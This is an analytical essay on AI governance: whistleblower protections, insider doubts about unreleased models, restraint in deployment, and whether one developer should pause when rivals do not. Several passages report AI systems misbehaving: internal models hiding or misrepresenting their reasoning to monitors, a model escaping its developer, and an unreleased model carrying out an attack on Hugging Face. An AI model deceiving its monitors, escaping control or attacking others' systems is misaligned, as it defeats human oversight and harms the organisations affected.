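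The Act also makes retaliation easier to prove. Once an employee has shown that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. This would help in cases like the one in January, where both sides agree that an employee objected and then lost her job but disagree about whether she lost it because she objected.

But a risk counts as "catastrophic" only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised late amendments that narrowed who qualifies for protection. The Act covers only employees whose jobs include assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who trains models, as Coxon did, might not qualify, and a contractor would not. The Act also does not protect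 reports to private organisations such as METR, so it probably would not have covered Korbak's conversations with them.

The European Commission's AI Office opened an online channel in November 2025 for anonymous reports of suspected breaches of the AI Act. Officials can ask the person follow-up questions without learning who they are. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report such breaches, including contractors and former staff, from retaliation. The directive mainly helps people who work in the EU. A researcher in San Francisco could use the channel, but she could hardly rely on the directive if her employer then fired her.

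The United States has no equivalent federal law for AI workers. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. The bill would also stop companies from using employment contracts to force such disputes into private arbitration. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and extended them to contractors. The protections were still proposals in August, when Sayidali and colleagues urged Congress to strengthen them.

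Sayidali and colleagues imagine an employee who foresaw that OpenAI's model could escape and told a government body. It is unclear whether current federal law would protect her. SB 53 would protect her only if she expected a catastrophe or a breach of the Act, while under Grassley's bill a substantial and specific danger would be enough. Grassley's test seems better, because an engineer who finds a hole in a test environment usually cannot say how much damage a model could do through it. A mistaken report to an official also does little harm beyond wasting the official's time.

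These protections would have done little to help the two employees who emailed OpenAI's executives, because they complained that OpenAI had carried on as before, not that it had punished them.

### Doubts about the strongest models

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. The article, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), relied on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced models hid their reasoning or wrote misleading accounts of it for the people monitoring them.

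Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. In the replies Mills reports, neither spokesperson denied that staff had such doubts.

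Readers cannot tell whether an unnamed source works on containing models or on selling them. Two dozen people are also a small fraction of the staff at companies with thousands of employees, and worried staff are probably more likely to talk to a reporter. But there are also biases in the other direction, because people who think these models are too dangerous to build are less likely to work for either company, and those who stay may own shares. An open letter from July calling for slower development is broader evidence of concern. More than a thousand staff of leading AI companies signed it, according to NPR. Still, someone can want the industry to slow down without thinking that a particular model is unsafe to release.

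Staff may also be wrong. OpenAI's researchers overestimated the danger of GPT-2, and an engineer who has watched a model evade its monitors may not be a good judge of what the public would gain from the model. This is a reason not to give staff the final decision, but they are still worth listening to because they have seen things that executives and regulators have not.

A company could easily find out how common such doubts are. Before a release, it could ask everyone who had worked with the model, in an anonymous survey, whether the safeguards were good enough, and give the board all the answers. It would have to treat reassuring answers as critically as worrying ones. In its survey about Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic followed up only the worrying answers, which could make the results look better but not worse.

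Some insiders would rather companies kept their strongest models internal than released them. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the attack on Hugging Face, which was carried out mostly by an unreleased model, supports this. A company that doesn't release a model still has to decide what its own staff may use it for.

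## Restraint in using AI

Restraint in using AI means asking whether a use is a good idea before adopting it, and not using a power merely because one has it. Once an organisation has a system, this question is easy to skip because each extra use takes little money or effort. A developer that keeps a powerful model to itself could still use it to write code, screen job applicants, or search employees' messages for signs of disloyalty. A hospital that buys an assistant to type up doctors' notes could also let it answer questions from patients' relatives.

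Restraint in using AI is closest to the traditional virtue of temperance. Aristotle's temperate person enjoys food and drink in the right amounts and on the right occasions, and isn't much troubled by going without. Aristotle thought people could also care too little for such pleasures, but that this was rare. Likewise, a restrained hospital uses AI where it helps patients, and its managers don't feel they are falling behind when they leave a job to a nurse.

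Restraint requires an organisation to judge which uses of AI are worthwhile. An organisation that bans AI altogether may have good reasons, but it has stopped making that judgement and is abstaining instead. A clinic that does without a program it could never afford isn't showing restraint either. Delay is harder to distinguish from restraint. A pause shows restraint only if the organisation would be willing to decide against the use. If a bank waits six months for a security check before letting software refuse loans, it has already decided on that use and is only waiting to begin. A restrained bank might decide that a person should always make the final decision to refuse a loan, however well the software performs.

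### What an organisation can limit

An organisation can limit what an AI system is used for, who may use it, how much it does by itself, and how fast its use spreads. Deploying organisations have to set most of these limits, because the supplier seldom sees who is using the system or how busy they are.

| Limit on | A hospital with a ranking program | A police force with face recognition |
|---|---|---|
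| Task | The program ranks emergency patients but has no say in sending them home | Officers search for suspects in serious crimes, not for people at a protest |
| User | Only trained emergency nurses | Only trained examiners, who record a reason for each search |
| Autonomy | A nurse confirms every low ranking | A match is a lead and never enough for an arrest |
| Pace | One site for three months, then a decision about the next | One district until outsiders have reviewed a year of searches |

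The limit on what an AI system may be used for is probably the easiest to lose. A police force that bought face recognition to find murderers will soon have a shoplifter on camera, and could run the same search in seconds. One remedy is to require the same approval for a new purpose as for a new tool.

### Prescriptions in Utah

A pilot in Utah that began on 5 October 2026 uses all four limits. In the pilot, an app from Nolla Health, a New York company, issues first prescriptions for acne without a visit to a doctor. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the app is open only to adults in Utah, does not cover severe acne, and can choose only creams and other topical treatments from preapproved plans.

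Doctors' oversight loosens in three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, a physician must approve each prescription before the patient receives it.
2. Up to the 500th patient, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews every case afterwards.
3. After that, physicians check only a sample.

ASCO AI in Oncology describes weekly samples in the last stage, but the company's post, quoted in ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), describes a monthly sample of 10 per cent, plus every case involving a side effect or an escalation. According to the post, the first two stages last at least four and eight weeks respectively. To move on, Nolla needs 95 per cent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

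These conditions are less demanding than they look. Nolla says that clinicians already agree with more than 96 per cent of the system's recommendations, and by that figure the system already meets the agreement target. By the rule of three, 500 patients without a serious adverse event would rule out only rates above about 6 in 1,000. That may be good enough for acne creams, which seldom do serious harm, but it would not be for heart drugs.

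The last stage depends heavily on patients reporting problems. If the AI wrote 1,000 prescriptions in a month and five were badly wrong, a random 10 per cent sample would have only a 41 per cent chance of including any of them (1 − 0.9⁵). The rule that a physician must see every case with a side effect therefore matters more than the sample.

Nolla accepted these limits in return for relief from state rules, so they are little evidence of its character. Utah's officials showed some restraint. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts twelve months, states that the arrangement is not an endorsement, and forbids Nolla to disclaim liability for harm caused by the system's outputs. But the state cannot waive federal law, and the legal scholar Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that the app may be a medical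 device needing federal review. Nolla would show restraint of its own if its physicians noticed something worrying that breached none of the targets and the company still chose not to advance to the next stage.

An earlier Utah pilot suggests that such stages can be more than a formality. Doctronic's AI handles renewals of 192 drugs for chronic conditions. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* explains that physicians were to check the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. About three months in, a clinician still had to authorise every request, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. That could reflect caution or just a slow start. The office had no robust evidence of benefit yet, because it had left most measures of it to later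 phases. Checking safety first makes sense, but the state may then loosen oversight before it knows whether the service is worth having.

### Waymo leaves the freeways

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had to cut back a service it had already expanded. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars entered a closed construction zone on a freeway near San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too, telling ABC News this was "in alignment with our safety-first principles" (*Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026).

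The order applied only in California. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* lists five areas where Waymo had offered freeway rides: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The suspension was therefore compulsory in the first two and legally voluntary in the other three. Even there Waymo had little choice, because if one of its cars had crashed in a Phoenix construction zone a week after California's warning, the crash would have been nearly impossible to defend.

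Waymo had also known about the problem for months. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* reported that the company's safety committee began meeting on 20 April to review six incidents from that month. Waymo announced its first freeway pause on 21 May (Reuters, *Waymo suspends freeway rides, pauses Atlanta operations amid safety fixes*, 2026). By then a passenger had posted that his car "blasted through cones" and sped away from the police. The company recalled 3,871 cars and updated their software. At the end of July, Barmann's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026) reported that the cars were about to return to Bay Area freeways.

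The May pause may not have been entirely voluntary. *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that the DMV said in November that the problem had persisted despite a "prior restriction" and corrective steps after incidents on 18 May. News reports mention no pause between the incidents of 5 and 6 November and the order on 11 November. A restrained company would probably have stopped by itself, since the new incidents showed that its repair had not worked. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles by the end of November.

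Waymo stopped carrying passengers only on freeways, where the fault arose. It kept running on ordinary streets and continued to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. It also had an argument against stopping at all, because it claims 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. If that held on freeways, sending passengers back to human drivers would injure some of them. But the figure covers all of Waymo's driverless miles, so it doesn't show how safe the cars are around people working in a closed lane. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) described cars that might enter such lanes at speed because they put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, a risk to workers who had not chosen to ride in a Waymo.

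### The facial-recognition moratoria of 2020

A supplier can also limit what its customers do. In June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition, and Amazon barred the police for a year from using its Rekognition system. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until Congress passed a law, grounded in human rights, to govern it. Researchers had shown that commercial face-analysis programs made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men.

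Amazon said it hoped a year would give Congress time to write rules, but Congress passed none, and in 2021 Amazon extended its ban until further notice. In January 2024 the news site FedScoop reported that the Justice Department had listed an FBI project using Rekognition among its uses of AI. Microsoft kept its ban and tightened it in 2024 to cover AI models it sells through its cloud service. IBM won a British government contract in 2023 for a biometrics system that would include face matching. American police forces could also buy from specialists such as Clearview AI, which had not joined the moratoria.

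The moratoria therefore restrained three suppliers much more than they restrained the police. A limit that a police force sets for itself applies no matter who sells it the software. Detroit's police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for stealing watches, after a face search wrongly matched him to the thief. In a 2024 settlement, the department agreed not to arrest anyone based on a face search alone. This was a good limit on autonomy, but the department accepted it only after a wrongful arrest and a lawsuit.

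### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about the same kind of limit, but the customer was a national government. Anthropic already sold its model Claude to the US military and wanted assurances that the military would not use it for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can keep a company's products out of defence contracts.

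Pentagon officials said they wanted neither of these uses, that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal, and that a contractor should permit every lawful use. The government also argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A developer can change how a model behaves by retraining it, and a commander would not want a supplier to do that during an operation.

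In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one of the two versions of the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the other version, which rested on a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that the majority accepted the government's argument about Anthropic's influence over its models. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported, and in mid-November the ruling still stood.

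An elected government has a better claim than an AI company to decide what its armed forces may do. Voters can remove the government, whereas nobody elected Anthropic's chief executive. If every supplier attached its own conditions, the military's options would depend on which company had won which contract. And a company that could switch off or alter a weapon system during a war would have a power no democracy should want it to have.

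But the Pentagon was acting as a customer, and it is not the legislature. The main American rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite. The supplier also knows more than the buyer about where a model fails, and if a model is too unreliable to choose targets, legal permission does not make it more reliable. The government can buy elsewhere, so a supplier that declines a sale is not overruling an election.

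The government was entitled to reject Anthropic's terms, but the designation is harder to defend because it may discourage other suppliers from saying that a use is unsafe. The security argument is also too broad, since it applies to any developer that can influence a model by updating it, including one that accepts every lawful use. The Pentagon could address that risk by insisting on a fixed copy of a model and testing each update before installing it.

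Ideally, Congress would set the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Until it does, a supplier should be free to refuse uses it thinks are wrong, as long as it states its conditions before the sale and doesn't enforce them later by secretly changing the model.

### Trust, care and value drift

Most organisations are more likely to use AI for ordinary work than for weapons, and in that work it may harm how people treat one another. *Virtuous Organizations in the Age of AI* (Giarmoleo, García Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) is concerned with *relational goods*, which are benefits such as trust, cooperation and mutual recognition that people create together and cannot own separately. The paper takes the term mainly from the sociologist Pierpaolo Donati.

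Giarmoleo and colleagues start from Alasdair MacIntyre's distinction between two kinds of good. A practice such as nursing has *internal goods*, including the skill of caring for patients and the satisfaction of doing it well. A hospital also needs *external goods*, such as money and prestige, to sustain the practice, but it may pursue them at the practice's expense. Giarmoleo and colleagues argue that nurses can achieve the internal goods only in relationships of trust. If automation weakens those relationships, nurses have fewer chances to learn to care well, and the hospital gets worse at caring for patients, which is its purpose. For example, a robot that helps lift patients may draw the nurse's attention away from them.

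One paper compares a hospital that avoids AI out of fear, one that adopts it whatever the consequences, and one that uses it to improve both efficiency and relationships. In the third, software reads X-rays and doctors spend the time saved with their patients. But a hospital short of money may use that time to see more patients instead, so managers who want the third outcome would have to decide in advance what the saved time is for. The evidence for the feared harm is limited, because the paper's argument is theoretical and several of the studies it draws on report what clinicians expect or fear from AI rather than what happened to their patients.

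*AI can slowly shift an organisation's core principles* (Bate and Lloyd, 2026) uses the term *value drift* for the way people's sense of what is normal or acceptable in an office slowly changes once AI makes some ways of working easier and more persuasive than others. A manager might have AI draft an employee's performance feedback to avoid an awkward conversation. The feedback reads more smoothly, but it is harder to tell what the manager thinks. Nobody has broken a rule, but if this becomes routine, people may come to treat sending a well-written document as giving honest feedback.

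Bate and Lloyd give examples but no measurements, so it is unclear how common such drift is. Some of it may be for the better. A manager who used to avoid all criticism might give useful feedback with the help of an AI draft. Their remedies are modest and would be worth trying even if drift is rare. They recommend that organisations regularly review AI-shaped decisions in areas such as hiring, ask whether the meaning of fairness or care is changing, and make clear who is responsible for the reasoning.

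Drift threatens restraint because a limit can lapse without anyone deciding to lift it. Suppose the hospital requires a nurse to confirm every low ranking. The program is nearly always right, so after six months the nurses confirm its rankings at a glance. The rule hasn't changed, but the program now makes the decision. The hospital could check for this by putting a few wrong rankings into training exercises and counting how many the nurses catch.

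### The cost of holding back

Patients can also suffer when a hospital doesn't use an AI tool. Giarmoleo and colleagues warn that hospitals that keep to traditional methods may leave patients with delays and higher costs. But much of their case against reluctance is about losing ground to competitors, which matters less to patients than whether they get treated.

Delaying the use of AI can also cause harm, as prescription renewals in Utah illustrate. Stanford HAI, a university institute that studies AI, notes that many patients face physical or cost barriers to seeing a physician for a renewal, and that shortages of rural clinicians will make this worse. To use invented figures, suppose that 10,000 people a year run out of medicine for this reason, that 1 in 200 of them comes to serious harm, and that an AI renewal service would prevent those cases but seriously harm 1 in 1,000. The service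 would prevent 50 cases of serious harm a year and cause 10, so each year of waiting would leave 40 more people seriously harmed. Nobody yet knows the real figures, but an organisation that considers only the harm the service might cause has not shown that it is being careful.

Physicians' and pharmacists' associations objected that AI "should NOT be making care decisions". This argument for abstaining from such uses of AI is strongest where a doctor would learn something by seeing the patient, and weaker for routine prescription renewals. The associations' members also have an interest in keeping the work. The worry that AI will erode relationships between doctors and patients is weaker here too, since a patient who cannot get to a doctor has no such relationship to lose. Restraint in such a case means limiting the service to drugs and patients for which the evidence is good, and expanding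 it as the evidence grows.

### Use inside the developer

The people who use a developer's strongest models are often its own staff, so no customer or patient can complain. The number of users is also a poor measure of danger when a model can act by itself, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Still, a developer can fairly say that internal use exposes fewer people and lets it watch the model closely, and that it has to use a model to find its faults. Some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI would rather their companies kept their strongest models internal for such reasons.

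Developers can set themselves the same limits as a hospital can. They could bar a model from working on the software that monitors it, give access to the model only to teams that need it, and review what a hundred agents did before running a thousand. OpenAI limited its models' autonomy in October when it resumed frontier training without internet access, but only after one of them had escaped.

Limits of this kind are mainly meant to prevent accidents. A developer with a model far better than anyone else's could also use it deliberately and lawfully for its own advantage, such as to trade shares or write a different lobbying argument for every member of Congress. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers weapons, hacking and AI research, and does not obviously rule out either use. A restrained developer would decide before the model was ready which of these uses to forgo, and would give its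 board the records it needed to check that the developer had kept to that decision.

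## Whether one developer should hold back when its rivals do not

A developer that gives up a profitable use of its strongest model, or stops training the next one, cannot make its rivals do the same. Executives often give this as a reason for not stopping. It is convenient for them, but it is also a serious moral argument, because if it is right, a company that holds back to protect the public may leave the public worse off.

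### The competition argument

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If a careful developer pauses, less careful ones will take the lead.
2. Their lead would be more dangerous than letting the careful developer continue.
3. Pausing alone can therefore raise the total risk.

Anthropic argues in the introduction to its Responsible Scaling Policy that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

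Whether the first premise is true depends on how long the pause lasts and how far behind the rivals are. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 lasted days or weeks, and Anthropic remained among the leading developers after withholding Mythos from general sale, so a short delay need not make a company lose its position, though a year's delay might. Companies do behave as if they believed the premise. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, called on all developers to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no developer paused. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) thinks this was because none could be confident that the others would follow.

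The second premise is harder to check, because every developer can think of itself as the careful one. OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July, and Anthropic admitted in August that it had left its biological weapons filters off for eleven months on some platforms. An outsider would struggle to say which company's lead is more dangerous.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion is only that pausing *can* raise the risk. Some invented figures show when it would. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 2 per cent if the careful developer continues and 3 per cent if it pauses and a rival takes the lead. If the pause succeeds, because the rivals slow down too or are too far behind to catch up, the chance falls to 0.5 per cent. If *q* is the chance that a rival takes the lead, the risk from pausing, in per cent, is:

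3*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*) = 0.5 + 2.5*q*

This is less than 2 only if *q* is less than 0.6. Pausing therefore lowers the risk if the chance of a rival taking the lead is under 60 per cent, and raises it if the chance is higher. More generally, if continuing carries a risk *c*, a rival's lead a higher risk *r*, and a successful pause a risk *s*, pausing helps when *q* is below (*c* − *s*)/(*r* − *s*). Changing one estimate at a time moves this threshold a long way:

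| Change to the example | Continuing | Rival's lead | Successful pause | Pausing helps if *q* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 3% | 0.5% | 60% |
| The developer's own work is safer | 1% | 3% | 0.5% | 20% |
| The rival is far more dangerous | 2% | 6% | 0.5% | 27% |
| The rival is only slightly worse | 2% | 2.2% | 0.5% | 88% |
| The pause achieves little | 2% | 3% | 1.5% | 33% |

If a rival is no more dangerous than the developer, pausing cannot raise the risk, however likely the rival is to take the lead. A developer that cites competition as a reason not to pause therefore has to show that its rivals are more dangerous, and by how much.

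### Who makes the estimates

Nobody can measure any of these figures, and the people best placed to estimate them work for the developer. Their mistakes are likely to favour continuing. It is pleasant to believe that one's own work is safe and one's rivals are reckless, and executives who worry about competition all day may well overestimate how close the rivals are. Many employees also own shares, which gives them a financial reason to continue.

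The developer's rivals have an interest too, since they gain if the leader pauses alone. The leader may prefer that everyone slow down together, because it would then keep its lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a related complaint about Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who called for slower development in September, when Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. An estimate can be right even if the person making it has an interest in the answer, but that interest is a good reason to have somebody else make it, preferably an evaluator who has seen inside several companies.

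Two honest developers can also both carry on when each would prefer that both stopped. Suppose each accepts the figures in the example, regards itself as the careful one, and thinks the other is 80 per cent likely to carry on and take the lead. Each calculates that pausing would carry a risk of 2.5 per cent, so it continues, even though stopping together would reduce the risk to 0.5 per cent. Game theorists call this an *assurance problem*. Each would stop if it could be sure the other would too, so reliable information might be enough to solve it. If leading is so profitable that each would rather carry on even when the other stops, they face a *prisoner's dilemma*, and they would need a penalty for breaking the agreement as well as reliable information.

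The argument also assumes that a developer should do whatever makes the total risk lowest. The philosopher Bernard Williams questioned this kind of assumption in 1973 with the case of George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons but is offered a job at a laboratory that develops them. If he refuses, a keener chemist will take the job and do more harm. Williams thought that George could reasonably refuse, because his own actions matter to him in a way that other people's do not. A developer's employees might feel the same. But a company that accepted a higher chance of catastrophe to avoid contributing to the danger itself would not obviously be acting well towards the people at risk. Williams's case is better at showing that there is something to regret in continuing, even if continuing is right, and that a company which feels no such regret has probably stopped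 looking for alternatives.

### Anthropic's dropped commitment

Until February 2026, Anthropic apparently rejected the competition argument. In the previous version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it publicly committed "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless it had safeguards that would "keep risks below acceptable levels".

The commitment had exceptions, which Williams and Freund trace through the footnotes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI. Under the first version, from 2023, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version went much further, letting Anthropic lower its own safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections.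 Anthropic would then press the US government to act.

Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, removed the commitment. The policy had reached version 3.4 by July, and still separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Many of the stronger safeguards are now only recommendations for the industry. An appendix says when competitors' conduct would commit Anthropic to act:

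- **Anthropic is ahead.** If it has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **Competitors are careful.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of this kind, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.
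- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt the safeguard at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

Only the first two can require a delay, and they apply only to models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress. In November METR found that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as the year before, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The policy's threshold uses a different baseline, the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much to the research.

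Both conditions also require evidence about companies that keep their best models secret. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether the conditions apply, and the appendix doesn't oblige it to wait when it doesn't know. A humble organisation would apply the opposite rule to its own products, treating a lack of evidence as a reason not to go ahead. Anthropic does add that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases. Since April the policy has also made clear that the company is free to pause, but this is not much of a commitment because any company is free to do so.

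### Reasons for the change

Anthropic gave competition as its main reason for easing its safety restrictions. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". But Anthropic also described three problems it had found by trying to follow the old policy.

First, Anthropic often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Second, governments had moved slowly, and politicians cared more about competitiveness than safety. Third, one company might be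 unable to implement some of the later safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that the security needed to stop the most capable states from stealing a model was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Another reason, according to Williams and Freund, is that the old policy gave Anthropic a motive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. This could make the company's own assessments less honest.

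They disliked the new version at first but came to see it more favourably. They describe three options for Anthropic. It could keep the commitment and pause, which it believed would mean falling behind. It could keep the commitment and use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little to the danger. Or it could openly drop the commitment and offer something else. They prefer the third, partly because Anthropic did not lower any of its existing protections and added a public list of safety goals, along with its Risk Reports. They had also doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

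Their criticisms are still substantial. Under the commitment, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have done more damage to Anthropic's reputation, and an actual pause would have been a credible warning to everyone else. Other companies copied the old policy and may now weaken theirs too. Anthropic could also have made more promises that did not depend on rivals, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals, or board approval before it deployed models above a certain capability. And if only collective action will work, they argue, the company should push harder for regulation. Amodei did call in June for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. The narrow draft bill that Anthropic showed Congress in the autumn fits less well with that call.

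### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic is "basically giving up on hard commitments" and will rely on arguments that it finds reasonable. He also complains that it had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient. Other critics say that Anthropic let people believe the commitment was binding, and that some people had made plans that relied on it.

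Anthropic gave up the commitment because it expected to need the exception, before the exception applied. In the second version of the policy, the exception applied only if another developer was passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic writes that the situation it fears, in which its own pause would leave less careful developers in front, "has not yet arisen". Its defenders can point out that the exceptions were in print and that the company had always called the policy a living document. Even so, readers of the earlier policy could reasonably have expected Anthropic to keep the commitment until an exception applied.

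Anthropic had kept the right to rewrite the commitment, so it was not strictly a promise, but it was close enough that people who relied on it had grounds for complaint. Correcting the public's impression years earlier would have been easy and honest. Still, the company explained its reasons and announced the change before the commitment had begun to hurt it, which was better than keeping the old wording until it needed to break the commitment.

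### Binding oneself or keeping room for judgement

According to Semafor, a member of Anthropic's board compared the old policy to being tied to a mast. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He knows his judgement will fail when he hears it, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to tighten the ropes if he begs to be released.

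A developer has similar grounds for binding itself. It can predict that it will be in a hurry when its next model is ready, and that the reasons for releasing it will seem better then than they do now. A rule written beforehand also gives outsiders something to check, lets rivals know what to expect, and can change how people work. Anthropic reports that the old policy pushed it to build better filters to stop its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons, because staff had to treat such safeguards as requirements for launching a model.

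The case for leaving room for judgement is that a developer knows less about what it will face than Ulysses, who knew exactly what the danger was and roughly when it would pass. When Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, its models were mostly chatbots, and it could not have known what a pause would involve in 2026 or what its rivals would be doing. A rule written without that knowledge may require something harmful. Aristotle relied on practical wisdom for the same reason. Strict rules may also tempt staff to misjudge a threshold to avoid a pause, an incentive that Williams and Freund describe. Anthropic would find this argument awkward to cite, because its staff might also misjudge a risk to avoid losing customers, and a looser policy leaves that motive in place.

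The more important difference is that Ulysses could not untie himself, whereas Anthropic can loosen its own policy if it wants to escape it. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer can propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Kaeslin would say that the commitment was never fully built in.

A company could commit in advance to who will decide, while leaving the decision itself open. For example, it might promise to stop work for thirty days if it judged the risk from a model unacceptable, and to resume only if trustees who own no shares in the company voted to do so and published their reasons. The trustees could still conclude that a rival's lead would be worse, but they would have less to gain from that conclusion. Anthropic has taken a step in this direction by requiring the Trust and the board to approve any Risk Report that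 relies heavily on the competition argument, but approving a report is a weaker power than deciding whether work continues.

### The unilateralist's curse

The competition argument concerns what happens when one developer stops and the others carry on. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), by Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, examines the opposite case, in which one carries on although the others have stopped. In one of its examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create a form of the virus that spreads through the air. Publishing the discovery might help people prepare defences, or help someone make a weapon. Each scientist means well and judges independently whether to publish, but the discovery becomes public if even one of them does.

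In situations like this, the most optimistic member of the group decides for everybody, and the most optimistic member is often the one who has made a mistake. Suppose five developers could each release something harmful, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one releases it is:

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41 per cent

With ten developers, the chance that at least one makes the mistake would be 65 per cent. The risk is higher only because more developers could make the mistake, not because any of them is more careless. Something similar happened with GPT-2, when two computer scientists published a full-sized copy while OpenAI was still withholding its own.

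Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest several remedies. Members of the group can share their evidence before anyone acts. Each member can adjust her estimate by asking how likely she is to be right if nobody else agrees with her. Or she can defer to the group, for instance by following the majority even if she is still convinced it is wrong. If the five developers released something only when at least three of them judged it safe, the chance of a harmful release would fall from 41 per cent to about 0.9 per cent.

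Disagreement is strong evidence under these assumptions. Suppose each developer judges both safe and harmful products correctly nine times out of ten. The other four are then 9⁴, or 6,561, times as likely to all examine a product and hold it back if it is harmful as if it is safe. A developer that had been 99 per cent sure the product was safe should now think it about 66 times as likely to be harmful as safe.

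Real developers are far from independent, because they use similar tests and hire one another's staff. Four of them could easily miss the same fault, or worry about the same imaginary one. A rival's silence may also mean that it has no comparable model, or no customers for it. Deferring to a group helps only if its members do not all err in the same direction. Developers all earn money from releases, so a vote among them would probably be too permissive. A better group would include evaluators, government scientists and people whom the release could harm.

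Deference can also prevent good releases. If any one of the five could block a release, and each had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly objecting to a good one, they would block 41 per cent of good releases. But a developer that pauses by itself does not stop its rivals from going ahead. The curse therefore gives a developer more reason to hesitate before acting alone than before pausing alone.

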